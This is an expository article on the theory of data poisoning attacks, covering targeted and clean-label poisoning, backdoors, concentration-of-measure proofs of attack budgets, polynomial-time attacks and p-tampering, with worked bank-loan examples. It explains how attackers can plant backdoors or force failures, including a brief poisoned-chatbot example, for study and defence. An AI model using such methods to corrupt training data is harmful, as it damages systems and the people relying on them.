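# High-Probability Guarantees for Data Poisoning Attacks

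## What it means to say that a poisoning attack succeeds with high probability

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker changes a machine-learning model's training data so that the model later fails in a way the attacker wants. The attacker does not need access to the finished model, and may only need to post reviews, edit web pages or upload pictures that a developer later collects. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) found in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that adding 3% of poisoned data could raise the test error of a sentiment classifier for IMDB film reviews from 12% to 23%, even with a simple defence in place.

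Whether a given attack works depends partly on luck, because the developer's data are a sample, training usually starts from random numbers, and some targets are easier to hit than others. Most claims about poisoning are therefore claims about probability, and researchers state them in forms that mean different things even though they look interchangeable.

### The parts of an attack

The learner is the procedure that turns a training set into a model. The training set is a list of n examples, each an input x with a label y. Theory usually assumes that the clean examples come independently from one distribution D, which no longer holds once an attacker edits the list.

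The poisoning budget limits the attacker to a number b of examples or a fraction η of the training set. A budget also needs a rule for which changes the attacker can make. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, distinguish attackers who replace examples, flip labels, add examples or remove them. An attacker who replaces examples can delete honest ones that would have protected the target, which an attacker who only adds examples cannot do. Experiments on images often use a budget of about 1%. In the main experiments of Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, this is roughly 500 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

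The bad event is the outcome the attacker wants. For the film reviews, it was a high overall error rate. It can also be any wrong prediction on one chosen input, or a specific wrong prediction on that input. Xu and colleagues, for example, count an attack as successful only if the model assigns the target to a class picked in advance. That is harder than causing just any mistake, so the same attack is less likely to succeed under this definition.

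In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to cause an error on one particular test input. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data so that its model approves his application, and who doesn't care what the model decides about other applicants.

In clean-label poisoning, every inserted example has a correct label. An attacker who wants a certain photograph of a plane classified as a bird might add faint, carefully computed noise to pictures of birds and leave the label "bird" on them. A person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. An attack can be both clean-label and targeted, because "clean-label" describes the attacker's method and "targeted" describes the goal.

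A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a road-sign classifier might read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread any stop sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit sign.

### Where chance enters

Five things in this set-up can be random.

- The draw of the clean data. Another sample from the same source would have given the attacker a different training set to work on, perhaps a more stubborn one.
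- The seed, meaning the random bits of training. They fix the initial weights of a neural network, the order in which it meets the data, and any random subsampling.
- The attacker's own coins. A search for good poison may begin from a random starting point. A proof that some successful poison set exists can do without these coins, because an average over coin tosses never beats the best single choice. A measured success rate cannot ignore them.
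- The choice of target. Hanneke and colleagues draw the target from D along with the training data. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, fix one input first and let only the training data vary.
- The sampling of outputs after deployment. A language model usually picks its words at random from a distribution, so one poisoned model can answer the same prompt harmfully once and harmlessly the next time.

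The general form of a high-probability claim about an attack is

Pr[ bad event under attack ] ≥ 1 − δ

where δ, the failure allowance, is the probability with which the claim may fail to hold. On its own this line has no definite meaning, and a small example is enough to show it.

Suppose a bank's learner decides an application by taking the majority decision on 101 identical past applications. Each past decision was a refusal with probability 0.6, independently of the others. An applicant who wants an approval can alter ten of these records. This is enough exactly when the file contains at most 60 refusals, which happens about 49% of the time over the draw of the records. Once the records are drawn, nothing random remains, so the attack is certain to work if there are 58 refusals and certain to fail if there are 65. The success probability of the same attack on the same learner is therefore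 49% if we treat the records as random, and 100% or 0% if we treat them as fixed.

Suppose the learner now uses a random seed to pick one record and copies its decision. Of the 101 records, 58 are refusals. If the attacker changes ten of those to "approve", 53 records read "approve", and the attack succeeds in 52% of training runs, whereas it was certain to succeed against the learner without a seed.

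What an attacker gains from trying again also depends on the source of the randomness. Suppose a poisoned chatbot gives the harmful reply with probability one half. If the randomness comes from output sampling, ten independent requests to the same model produce at least one harmful reply with probability about 99.9%. If it comes from the training seed, training either planted the backdoor or failed to, and if it failed, repeating the request won't help.

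A usable claim therefore has to state what is fixed and what varies. One of the theorems of Mahloujifar and colleagues is a good example. It fixes a test input and a deterministic learner, which has no seed, and lets the attacker read the whole training set before changing part of it. The prediction on that input is then wrong with probability at least 1−γ over the draw of the training set, where γ is the allowed failure probability. For a learner with a seed, they suggest defining the bad event on the distribution of trained models, for example "more than half of all seeds give a wrong prediction on x". The training data alone then determine whether the event has occurred.

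### The order of quantifiers

Naming the sources of randomness is not quite enough, because the order of "there is" and "for most" changes the meaning as well. Three statements sound much alike:

1. There is one poison set that works for most seeds.
2. For most seeds, there is some poison set that works.
3. For every learner, there is some distribution on which an attack works.

Suppose again that the learner copies one record at random from a file of 65 refusals and 36 approvals, and that the applicant can alter only one record. If he has to act before the learner picks, he can at best raise the approvals from 36 to 37 out of 101, so statement 1 is false. If he knows which record the learner will pick, he can alter that one and win under every seed, so statement 2 is true.

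Gao and colleagues define a loss for each of the two situations. Their weak loss takes one poison set S′, averages the damage over seeds r, and then looks for the S′ with the highest average. Their default loss fixes the seed first and looks for the worst S′ for that seed. Averaged over seeds, the two stand in a fixed relation:

max over S′ of E_r[ loss ] ≤ E_r[ max over S′ of loss ]

An attack of the first kind therefore also counts as one of the second kind, and the converse fails, as the loan applicant found. (The literature calls the seed private when the attacker must choose without seeing it and public when he sees it first.)

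*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of the same form as Statement 3. For every learner and every sample size, there exist a distribution and an attacker within the budget that together force at least a stated amount of extra error. The distribution is chosen after the learner and the sample size, so the proof can tailor it to both. The theorem therefore shows that no learner is safe on every distribution, but not whether the records at the loan applicant's bank come from one of the bad ones. It also bounds the expected error, which can rise noticeably even when no single attack is close to certain to succeed.

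This order is easy to get wrong, even in published work. Hanneke and colleagues put the distribution first in one of their impossibility theorems, which states that some distribution exists on which every learner has at least a certain error under attack. The theorem concerns distributions that the hypotheses under study can fit with error as close to zero as one likes. For any one such distribution, a learner could ignore the training data and always return a nearly perfect hypothesis. Poisoning cannot affect that learner, so the theorem cannot hold as written. It makes sense with the learner first and the distribution second, as in the theorem by Chornomaz and colleagues.

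### An average success rate and a high-probability claim

Experimenters usually report an average success rate. Suppose an experimenter attacks 100 targets, trains ten models for each, and the attack succeeds in 800 of the 1,000 runs. The average is 80% whether the attack succeeded in eight of the ten runs for every target, or in all ten runs for 80 targets and in none for the other 20.

An attacker who can choose the victim would much prefer the second case, since the attack is certain to succeed on 80 of the targets. An attacker with one particular target, like the loan applicant, has an 80% chance of success in the first case. In the second, the attack is certain either to succeed or to fail, and the attacker may not know which. If the developer trains three independent models on the poisoned data, the attack on a given target succeeds against at least one of them with probability 99.2%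 in the first case. In the second case, training more models doesn't change the outcome for any target.

A claim that the attack succeeds with probability at least 95% on a given target is false for every target in the first case and true for 80 of them in the second. The average cannot decide between the two, though it does carry some information. If the average success rate over targets is p, then at least a share

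(p − q) / (1 − q)

of the targets must fall in at least a share q of their runs, for any q below p. The reason is simple bookkeeping: the targets above the line contribute at most 1 each to the average, and the ones below it contribute less than q. An average of 80% thus guarantees that 60% of the targets fall at least half the time, and it guarantees nothing about targets that fall 95% of the time. An average of 99% is much more informative, since at least 90% of the targets must then fall in at least 90% of their runs. The same arithmetic works with data sets in place of targets.

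Success rates also vary between targets in practice. Xu and colleagues measured success separately for each target and found that attacks always succeeded against many targets but usually failed against a sizeable minority.

### Terms from learning theory

Many proofs about poisoning use the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A learner is PAC for a class of hypotheses (candidate models) if, for any error level ε and any failure allowance δ, some finite number of examples is enough for it to return a model with error at most ε with probability at least 1−δ, on every distribution that the setting allows. In Gao and colleagues' version for targeted poisoning, the probability 1−δ is over the training data and the seed, and ε limits the share of test inputs on which an attacker can force an error, even with separate poison for each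 input. The definition therefore bounds an average over targets, with high probability over data and seeds. If a class is not learnable under attack, then for some ε and δ there are distributions on which the error exceeds ε with probability greater than δ. That δ might be only 1%, so a proof that a class is not learnable does not by itself show that an attack succeeds with high probability.

In the realizable setting, some hypothesis in the class makes no errors on the clean distribution. The agnostic setting drops this assumption and measures excess error, which is the learner's error minus that of the best hypothesis in the class. For example, if the label is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, the best constant guess is wrong 40% of the time. A learner that is wrong 45% of the time under attack then has an excess error of 5 percentage points, and the other 40 points are not due to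 the attack.

The VC dimension measures how flexible a hypothesis class is. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them 0 or 1, some hypothesis in the class produces exactly that labelling. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane, with 1 on one side and 0 on the other, shatter the corners of a triangle but no set of four points, so d = 3. The VC dimension matters for targeted poisoning because n training examples spread evenly over d unrelated points leave only about n/d at each point. An attacker who knows the target can make all ηn allowed changes at that point and corrupt a fraction of about dη of the examples there.

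By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. Chornomaz and colleagues apply it to many hypotheses at once. With 4,000 clean examples, their inequality gives a chance of at most 0.009% that one fixed hypothesis's sample error differs from its true error by more than 5 percentage points. For 1,000 hypotheses, the union bound then gives a chance of at most about 9% that any of them is that far off.

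### Results with no exception probability

A deterministic worst-case result holds for every data set, or for every attack within the budget. In the loan example, suppose the majority-vote learner has 101 records, 80 of them refusals. An applicant who changes 29 records leaves at least 51 refusals, so the learner still refuses him, whichever records he changes and however much computing power he has. Changing 30 refusals to approvals is enough to make it approve him. This result involves no δ because it concerns one file that already exists. How often a bank's file would have so wide a margin is a separate question, and its answer is a probability.

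A certificate is a guarantee of this type for a prediction. As Hanneke and colleagues define it, a certificate gives a distance for each input, and the prediction for that input stays the same if the given training set is replaced by any other within that distance. A stable prediction may still be wrong. Gao and colleagues also distinguish learners whose certificates are valid for all training sets from those whose certificates are valid only for most. With the second kind, the guarantee again has an exception probability.

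Many results are worst-case in one respect and probabilistic in another. The central quantity in Hanneke and colleagues, the adversarial risk of a learner, is

Pr over S and (x, y) [ some S′ within the budget makes the prediction on x differ from y ]

The expression inside the brackets uses the worst possible attack for each sample and target. The sample and target are random, and the final result is an average over both. A "worst-case" claim, like a "high-probability" claim, should therefore specify whether it applies over attacks, data sets, distributions or targets. When Xu and colleagues argue for worst-case evaluation, for instance, they mean that experimenters should test attacks on the targets that are hardest to poison.

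A guarantee can also rely on assumptions instead of an exception probability. Steinhardt and colleagues give an approximate bound on the loss across a broad family of attacks. They assume that the data set is large enough for training and test error to stay close, and that outliers in the clean data have little effect on the model.

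## Proofs from concentration of measure: small changes to the data reach a rare failure

Suppose that a learner fails on one clean data set in twenty. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that an attacker can make any such learner fail almost every time by replacing a small number of training examples with other correctly labeled ones. The number of replacements grows only like the square root of the number of training examples, so the share of the data that the attacker has to replace shrinks as the data set grows.

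The theorem covers any deterministic learner and any bad event that depends only on the trained model, such as a test error above some threshold or a wrong label on one chosen input. Let μ be the probability of the bad event on clean data and δ the failure allowance. An attacker with a budget of

b = √( n · ln(1/(μδ)) )

replacements can then raise the probability of the bad event from μ to at least 1 − δ, where ln is the natural logarithm.

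A counting example shows where the square root comes from. A bank holds 10,000 past records, each independently an approval with probability one half, and its learner approves a new application if and only if at least 5,083 of the records are approvals. The number of approvals averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so the learner approves on about 5% of data sets. But 99% of data sets contain at least 4,884 approvals, so an applicant who can change 199 records, about 2% of the total, can almost always get the loan. In general, chance alone moves the count by amounts of order √n, so an attacker who can change a few times √n records can turn a typical data set into one that would rarely occur by chance.

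This is unsurprising for a learner that only counts, but the theorem holds even when nobody can describe how the learner depends on the data, as with a neural network trained from a fixed seed.

### The distance to a failure

The Hamming distance between two data sets of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. Let the bad set B consist of all clean data sets on which the learner fails, and let f(S) be the Hamming distance from a data set S to the nearest member of B. For example, f(S) is 0 if the learner already fails on S, and 3 if making it fail takes a minimum of three replacements.

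An attacker with budget b can succeed on S whenever f(S) ≤ b, so a lower bound on Pr[ f(S) ≤ b ] is also a lower bound on the best attacker's success probability. The probability is over the draw of the clean data.

B contains only data sets that the clean source could have produced. When the attacker moves S to the nearest member of B, every example he inserts could have occurred naturally with its correct label, so the attack is automatically clean-label. Where the labels themselves are random, as in the bank's file, the equivalent guarantee is that each inserted record could have occurred.

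The proof uses the fact that changing a single example changes f by at most 1. Suppose S is seven replacements away from B, and S* differs from S in one example. Starting from S*, the attacker can undo that difference and then make the seven replacements, so f(S*) is at most 8. The same argument with S and S* exchanged shows that f(S*) is at least 6.

### McDiarmid's inequality

McDiarmid's inequality, named after the mathematician Colin McDiarmid, applies to any function g of n independent random draws for which changing the i-th draw alone changes g by at most cᵢ. For every t > 0,

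Pr[ g ≤ E[g] − t ] ≤ exp( −2t² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²) )

and the same bound holds for Pr[ g ≥ E[g] + t ]. Here E[g] is the mean of g and exp(x) is eˣ. The draws have to be independent, but they need not come from the same distribution, and g can be as complicated as one likes.

Aubrun, Garivier and Gribonval sketch the usual proof in *Concentration of measure in probability and high-dimensional statistical learning*. They reveal the draws one at a time and update a forecast of g after each. The forecast starts at the mean of g and ends at its actual value. Because the draws are independent, the i-th one carries no information about later ones, so it can shift the forecast only by a limited amount. Each shift averages zero given the earlier draws, so the forecasts form a martingale. Upward and downward shifts largely cancel, and Azuma's inequality bounds the probability that their total is large.

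For the distance f, every cᵢ equals 1, so the sum in the denominator is n. With 10,000 examples, the probability that f exceeds its mean by 152 or more is at most 1%, even though f could be as large as 10,000.

### Applying the inequality twice

The first application bounds the mean of f, which we call a. Setting t = a in the lower-tail inequality gives

μ = Pr[ f = 0 ] = Pr[ f ≤ a − a ] ≤ exp( −2a²/n )

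and solving for a gives

a ≤ √( n · ln(1/μ) / 2 ).

People usually use McDiarmid's inequality to show that a large deviation from the mean is unlikely. Here we already know that f = 0 has probability μ, and we use the inequality to bound the mean. If the mean were far above zero, f = 0 would have probability less than μ.

The second application deals with data sets that are unusually far from B. Setting t = √( n · ln(1/δ) / 2 ) in the upper-tail inequality makes the right-hand side exactly δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, f(S) is at most

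b = √( n · ln(1/μ) / 2 ) + √( n · ln(1/δ) / 2 ).

The first term takes the attacker from an average data set to a failure. The second is a reserve for the less convenient ones.

Information theorists call this fact the blowing-up lemma, because it describes how a set grows when one adds all its near neighbours. Ahlswede, Gács and Körner proved a version in 1976. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) describes their proof as rather technical. McDiarmid's inequality gives a proof of a few lines, as in *Random noise increases Kolmogorov complexity and Hausdorff dimension* (2018). *A strong converse for stabilizer codes over Pauli channels* (2026), a paper on quantum error correction, uses the inequality twice to get the constants above.

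Mahloujifar and colleagues use McDiarmid's inequality only for the mean. For the full theorem they use Michel Talagrand's inequality from *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, which gives the single square root at the start of this section. The sum of two square roots is never larger than this single root, because (√A + √B)² ≤ 2(A + B) for any non-negative A and B, and the two are equal when μ = δ.

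The bound on the mean also gives an attack that always succeeds. An attacker with no fixed limit on replacements can move from any data set to the nearest bad one. The number of replacements is random, since it depends on the original data set, but its average is at most √( n · ln(1/μ) / 2 ).

### The size of the budget

With n = 10,000, a clean failure probability of 5% and a failure allowance of 1%, the first term is about 122 and the second about 152, so about 275 replacements are enough, or 2.7% of the data. Talagrand's inequality gives 276. With a million examples, both terms are ten times as large, so about 2,740 replacements are enough, or 0.27% of the data.

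The budget depends only weakly on μ as long as μ does not depend on n. The table gives approximate budgets for δ = 1%.

| Clean failure probability μ | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 275 (2.7%) | 2,740 (0.27%) |
| one in a million | 415 (4.1%) | 4,150 (0.41%) |
| exp(−n/100) | 860 (8.6%) | 72,200 (7.2%) |

Making the failure 50,000 times rarer, from 5% to one in a million, raises the budget by only about 50%. In the last row, μ shrinks exponentially with n, so a larger data set does little to reduce the share the attacker needs.

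These budgets are enough for an attack on any learner, though much smaller ones may be enough for particular learners. They are close to the smallest budgets that would work for every learner. For example, the bank that wanted 5,083 approvals had the same n and nearly the same μ as the first cell of the table, and the applicant needed 199 changes, while the theorem's budget is 275. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, state that the dependence on n, μ and δ is optimal in general, up to a constant factor.

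### What the attack makes likely

The attack makes a rare outcome common, so the damage depends on how bad that outcome is. Suppose a learner's test error is usually close to 8.0% and rises above 8.3% on one clean data set in twenty. Replacing about 275 of 10,000 examples makes an error above 8.3% nearly certain, but the theorem does not imply that the error rises much above 8.3%. For the same number of replacements to make an error above 30% nearly certain, the learner would already have to exceed 30% on one clean data set in twenty.

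Etesami and colleagues give this as one reason such attacks do not contradict the known defences against poisoning. Some of those defences estimate the parameters of a distribution, and the others keep a classifier's overall error below a bound. The attack raises the probability that the trained model has a given yes-or-no property, which it can do while the overall error stays within the bound.

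The consequences can be more serious in targeted poisoning, where the relevant μ is the probability, over clean data sets, that the learner gets the target wrong. Test accuracy doesn't determine this probability. A learner with an average error of 5% may get each input wrong on 5% of data sets, in which case the theorem applies to every target with μ = 5%. It may instead get the same 5% of inputs wrong on every data set and the rest always right. For an input it always gets right, B is empty, and no set of correctly labelled examples causes the error.

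### Independent examples

McDiarmid's inequality requires independent draws, and the conclusion can fail without them. Suppose a single branch of the bank supplies the entire file. With probability 5% the branch is lenient and every record is an approval; otherwise it is strict and every record is a refusal. A learner that takes the majority decision approves the applicant with probability 5% on clean data, as in the earlier example. On the other 95% of files, the applicant has to change at least half of the records to be approved.

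Real data often lie between this extreme and full independence. A web crawl, for instance, may collect many pages by the same author. If groups of examples are independent of each other, the general form of the inequality still applies, with each group as one draw. If a million examples come from 10,000 independent authors who contribute 100 each, redrawing one author's contribution can change f by up to 100. The sum of the cᵢ² is then 10,000 × 100², or 100 million, instead of one million. The guaranteed budget for μ = 5% and δ = 1% rises from about 2,740 to about 27,400 replacements, or 2.7% of the data. In general, groups of size k multiply the budget by √k.

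Etesami and colleagues also prove a version for dependent data, but their attacker changes examples while the data are still arriving, and later examples respond to the changes already made. In the two-branch example, changing the first record to an approval would make all the following records approvals too. Changing the first record in a finished file would leave the others as they were.

### What the attacker knows and controls

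The attacker in the proof reads all n examples in advance and can choose which ones to replace. He also knows the learner and the true labelling rule, because he has to recognise which data sets belong to B. The theorem does not cover an attacker who can only add examples, such as someone who posts fake reviews.

Mahloujifar and colleagues contrast this with their earlier attacks, in which the attacker tampered with a fraction p of the data without knowing the examples still to come. Those attacks raised the error only by an amount proportional to p. An attacker who knows all the data and freely chooses which examples to change can do much more damage, but a developer who can rule out such an attacker has no reason to treat 275 in 10,000 as the threshold.

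The proof also requires that the training set alone determines whether the learner fails. If failure depends on a seed that the attacker cannot see, the distance f has no clear meaning.

### How rare a failure protects the learner

The remaining assumption is that the failure already occurs with probability μ on clean data. The attacker's share of the data tends to zero whenever μ shrinks more slowly than exponentially in n. For example, if μ falls like 1/n, or like any fixed power of 1/n, the budget grows only slightly faster than √n. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the usual arguments in PAC learning do not guarantee a failure probability smaller than a fixed power of 1/n, so those guarantees alone do not exclude a learner from the theorem.

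Exponential decay changes the result. If μ = exp(−cn) for some constant c, the first term of the budget becomes

√( n · cn / 2 ) = n · √(c/2)

which is a constant fraction of the data set. At c = 2 the fraction reaches 100%, and from there on the theorem only promises that an attacker who can replace the entire data set will succeed.

Majority voting shows that such learners exist. Suppose a bank takes the majority decision on 10,001 records, each a refusal with probability 0.6. A majority of approvals then has probability about e⁻²⁰⁸, or one in 10⁹⁰. The bound on the mean number of replacements is about 1,020. The true mean is about 1,001, because on average 6,001 of the records are refusals and the applicant has to bring them down to 5,000. The applicant needs to change about 10% of the records, however many the bank collects.

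Gao and colleagues use voting to protect much more general learners. They show that any class that is PAC-learnable in the realizable setting has a learner that withstands every budget growing more slowly than n, including √n, on most targets. Their learner divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. Suppose a million examples are divided into 100,000 parts of ten, and each part's model is wrong on a certain target with probability one quarter. About 25,000 models are wrong before any attack, so the attacker needs about 25,000 more for a majority. Each replaced example affects only one model, so the attack takes about 25,000 replacements, roughly nine times the 2,740 that are enough against any learner with μ = 5%.

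Both theorems are correct. On this target, the vote fails on clean data with probability μ below e⁻¹²⁵⁰⁰, which is too small for the concentration theorem to guarantee a successful attack with a budget of 2,740. However, the protection requires training each model on only ten examples. On a target where models trained on so few examples are usually wrong, the vote is wrong even without an attack. Larger parts give better models but fewer votes, so the attacker needs fewer changes.

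The first step of the derivation also implies that if an attacker needs to replace a share c of the data on average, then μ is at most exp(−2c²n). With n = 10,000 and c = 5%, this bound is e⁻⁵⁰, or less than one failure in 10²¹ data sets. A learner can therefore resist a constant share of poison only if its failures on clean data are exponentially rare. No experiment could confirm a rate that low by counting failures, so the evidence has to come from a proof about the learner.

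Exponential rarity is necessary for this kind of resistance, but not sufficient. For example, a learner might work perfectly unless the file contains a record with one particular 5,000-digit number in its comment field, in which case it approves every applicant. If such numbers occur at random, this failure almost never happens on clean data, but an attacker who knows the number can cause it by replacing a single record. The theorem gives a budget that is always enough, but it cannot show that a smaller one will fail.

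### Existence without a method

The proof shows that most data sets are within b replacements of a bad one. It has the attacker choose the nearest member of B but gives no procedure for finding it. With 10,000 examples, there are roughly 10⁵⁴⁵ ways to choose which 275 to replace, and the attacker must also choose the replacements.

Changing the data at random helps the attacker little. If the attacker picks 275 positions at random and fills them with fresh draws from the clean source, the result has the same distribution as an untouched data set, so the learner still fails with probability μ, averaged over data sets. Etesami and colleagues note that naive sampling in the neighbourhood of a given data set will probably miss B, even when B has members nearby.

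The theorem rules out any defence that would hold against every attacker with this budget and knowledge, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could search through all the possibilities. It does not show whether a defence could rely on the difficulty of that search. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) addressed this question with a polynomial-time attack, and Etesami and colleagues settled it for a wider range of μ.

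## Attacks that can be computed, and attackers who control a random share of the data

Trying every key would break most encryption schemes in principle, but nobody has the computing power to do it. A developer could hope for similar safety even if a nearby bad data set exists, as long as it is too hard to find.

*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, by Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody, largely ended this hope for failures that are not too rare on clean data. Their attack runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The attacker decides whether to replace each example as it arrives.

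### Following the forecast

Let Fᵢ be the probability that the learner fails, given the first i examples and assuming all later ones are clean. Before any data arrive, F₀ = μ. For a deterministic learner, nothing random remains after the last example, so Fₙ is 1 if the learner fails and 0 if it doesn't.

As in the proof of McDiarmid's inequality, this forecast is a martingale on clean data:

E[ Fᵢ₊₁ | first i examples ] = Fᵢ

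This is because Fᵢ already averages over every possible next example. Suppose a bank takes the majority decision on three records, each an approval with probability one half. The forecast for a majority of approvals starts at 50%. If the first record is an approval, the forecast rises to 75%, because only one of the other two must also be an approval. If the first record is a refusal, it falls to 25%. The average of 75% and 25% is the original 50%.

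The attacker sets a small threshold λ. If some correctly labelled example would raise the forecast by at least λ, he inserts it. Otherwise, if keeping the example that has arrived would lower the forecast by λ or more, he replaces it with the best one available. He leaves all other examples alone.

For the bank that approves an application if at least 5,083 of its 10,000 records are approvals, the forecast starts at 5%. With λ set to 0.000165, one more approval would raise the forecast by about 0.001, which is more than λ, so the applicant writes "approve" in the first record and in roughly the next 410. About half of these records would have been approvals anyway, so he has changed about 205 of them. The forecast is now above 99%, and another approval would raise it by less than λ, so he stops and intervenes again only if later refusals pull the forecast back down.

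The same rules work against any deterministic learner. The examples the attacker leaves alone each move the forecast by less than λ, and on average they don't lower it. His replacements never lower it either. The learner can therefore avoid the failure only if the untouched examples together pull the forecast down by at least μ, from its starting value to zero. By Azuma's inequality, the probability of this is at most

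exp( −μ² / (2nλ²) )

and λ = μ / √( 2n · ln(1/δ) ) makes it equal to δ. Each replacement raises the forecast by at least λ on average, and the total rise averages at most 1 − μ, so the average number of replacements is at most (1 − μ)/λ. For n = 10,000, μ = 5% and δ = 1%, this is about 5,770. The applicant at the bank needs far fewer, but the bound has to cover every learner.

### Forecasts from simulation

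In practice the attacker has to estimate the forecast. He completes the data set with fresh clean examples, trains the learner, checks whether it fails, and repeats this many times. He needs a source of correctly labelled examples and must be able to run the learner, but he doesn't have to understand how it works.

Suppose each estimate is usually within τ of the truth. Over n examples these errors can add up to a drift of a few times nτ, which uses up part of the distance μ between the starting forecast and zero. Some estimates will also miss by more than τ. With both effects included, the proof gives

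Pr[ bad event ] ≥ 1 − exp( −(μ − 3nτ)² / (2n(λ + 4τ)²) ) − 4nτ.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody choose τ so small that the last term uses at most half of the failure allowance δ, and leave the other half for the exponential term. The resulting average budget is

(2/μ) · √( n · ln(2/δ) )

replacements. With a million examples, μ = 5% and δ = 1%, this is about 92,000 replacements, or 9.2% of the data. With 10,000 examples it is about 9,200, or 92%, which is hardly an achievement. Because of the factor 1/μ, the theorem gives nothing useful once μ falls to about 1/√n. The budget is also only an average, so some runs may need more. If the bad event is a test error above some level, the attacker has to estimate that error too, and the theorem then guarantees an error of only 99% of the level.

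An attack that runs in polynomial time can still take far too long to be practical. For n = 10,000 and the same μ and δ, the settings in the proof require about 3 × 10¹⁶ training runs to estimate one forecast. The theorem rules out a defence that forces every successful attack to take exponential time, but it does not show that anyone could run this attack on a large neural network.

### Rarer failures

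Etesami and colleagues removed the factor 1/μ by measuring changes in the forecast as ratios. Their attacker intervenes when he can multiply the forecast by at least e^λ, or when the new example would divide it by at least e^λ. If the forecasts are exact, this attack always succeeds, because no step can reduce the forecast to zero.

Logarithms give the number of replacements. Over the whole attack, ln F rises from ln μ to 0, a total of ln(1/μ). Each replacement contributes at least λ on average, and each step loses at most λ²/2 on average to chance. If K is the number of replacements, then

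λ · E[K] − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/μ)

and the best choice of λ gives E[K] ≤ √( 2n · ln(1/μ) ), exactly twice the average in the existence proof. The table compares average budgets for a million examples, with δ = 1% where it matters.

| Clean failure probability μ | Existence proof | Mahloujifar and Mahmoody | Etesami and colleagues, exact forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,220 | 92,000 | 2,450 |
| 0.1% | 1,860 | more than the whole data set | 3,720 |

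Very small forecasts are hard to estimate with low relative error. If the forecast is one in a million, a thousand simulated training runs will almost always contain no failure. The attacker therefore gives up if the forecast falls below a set floor, and the proof shows that this rarely happens. The full theorem guarantees that the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, stays within a budget of order √( n · ln(1/(μδ)) ), and runs in time polynomial in n, 1/μ and 1/δ. This budget is a fixed limit instead of an average. With exact forecasts, 10,000 examples, μ = 5% and δ = 1%, the analysis gives a limit of about 551 replacements, about twice the 276 from Talagrand's inequality.

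The same paper proves that simpler searches may need exponentially many tests if the attacker tests only data sets that he could produce from the original within his budget, or if he decides in advance which data sets to test. The online attack avoids this problem because its simulations fill in all the later examples afresh, so most of the data sets it tests are far from the original.

Computational hardness can still protect a learner whose failure probability μ is extremely small, because the attack's running time grows with 1/μ. An attacker who relies on simulation would need about 10⁹⁰ training runs to see a failure of probability 10⁻⁹⁰. For the same reason, he would never find the 5,000-digit number that makes a learner approve every applicant.

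### The learners covered

The poisoning theorem in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* requires a deterministic learner that runs in polynomial time, although the abstract says "any learning algorithm". The main theorem of Etesami and colleagues is about sets of data sequences, not learners, but they also assume a deterministic learner when they apply it to poisoning. Like the existence proof, both poisoning results therefore cover a neural network only if the attacker knows its random seed.

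Neither attack requires knowledge of future examples, so an attacker could carry out either one while the developer is still collecting data. However, the attacker must see each example before deciding whether to replace it, and must be able to replace any example he chooses, including those from honest contributors.

### Control over a random share

In a p-tampering attack, a weaker attacker controls each example independently with probability p. He can replace the examples he controls with any correctly labelled ones, and he knows the earlier examples but not the later ones. Austrin, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Cryptography with Tamperable Randomness*, studied such attacks in cryptography, where the attacker controls some of the random bits that honest parties use. In machine learning, p-tampering is a special case of the malicious-noise model in which all the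 labels stay correct.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, gave a polynomial-time attack whose gain depends on the variance of the outcome. For a yes-or-no event, their formula means that the probability rises from μ to about

μ / (1 − p + pμ)

or more. With μ = 5% and p = 10%, this is 5.5%. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, proved a stronger bound for data from several providers. If the attacker has partial control of every provider, it becomes

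μ → μ^(1−p)

which gives 0.05^0.9, or about 6.7%.

*Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018), the earlier version, describes an attack that shows where the exponent comes from. Whenever the attacker controls an example, he draws a candidate from the clean source, completes the data set at random and trains the learner. If the learner fails, he inserts the candidate. Otherwise he draws another and repeats the test. This multiplies each candidate's probability by exactly the ratio of the forecast after adding it to the forecast before.

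On a clean data set that makes the learner fail, the forecast goes from μ to 1, so the n successive ratios multiply to 1/μ. The attacker contributes only the ratios for the examples he controls, which are a share p of the total on average. The geometric mean of their product is therefore (1/μ)^p. The success probability is μ times the product's arithmetic mean, which is never smaller than its geometric mean, so the attack succeeds with probability at least μ · (1/μ)^p = μ^(1−p).

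### Why choosing the examples matters so much

For some learners, p-tampering can do no better than this. Suppose a bank approves an application only if none of its 10,000 records carries a fraud flag, and each untampered record carries one with probability 0.03%. Without an attack, the file has no flags about 5% of the time. An attacker with p = 10% controls about 1,000 records and can clear any flags among them. The other 9,000 must be free of flags by chance, so the attack succeeds about 6.7% of the time.

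An attacker who can choose which records to replace looks for the flags. A file has three on average, and eight replacements are enough on 99.6% of files. He does much better with eight records than an attacker who controls a random share of the data does with a thousand.

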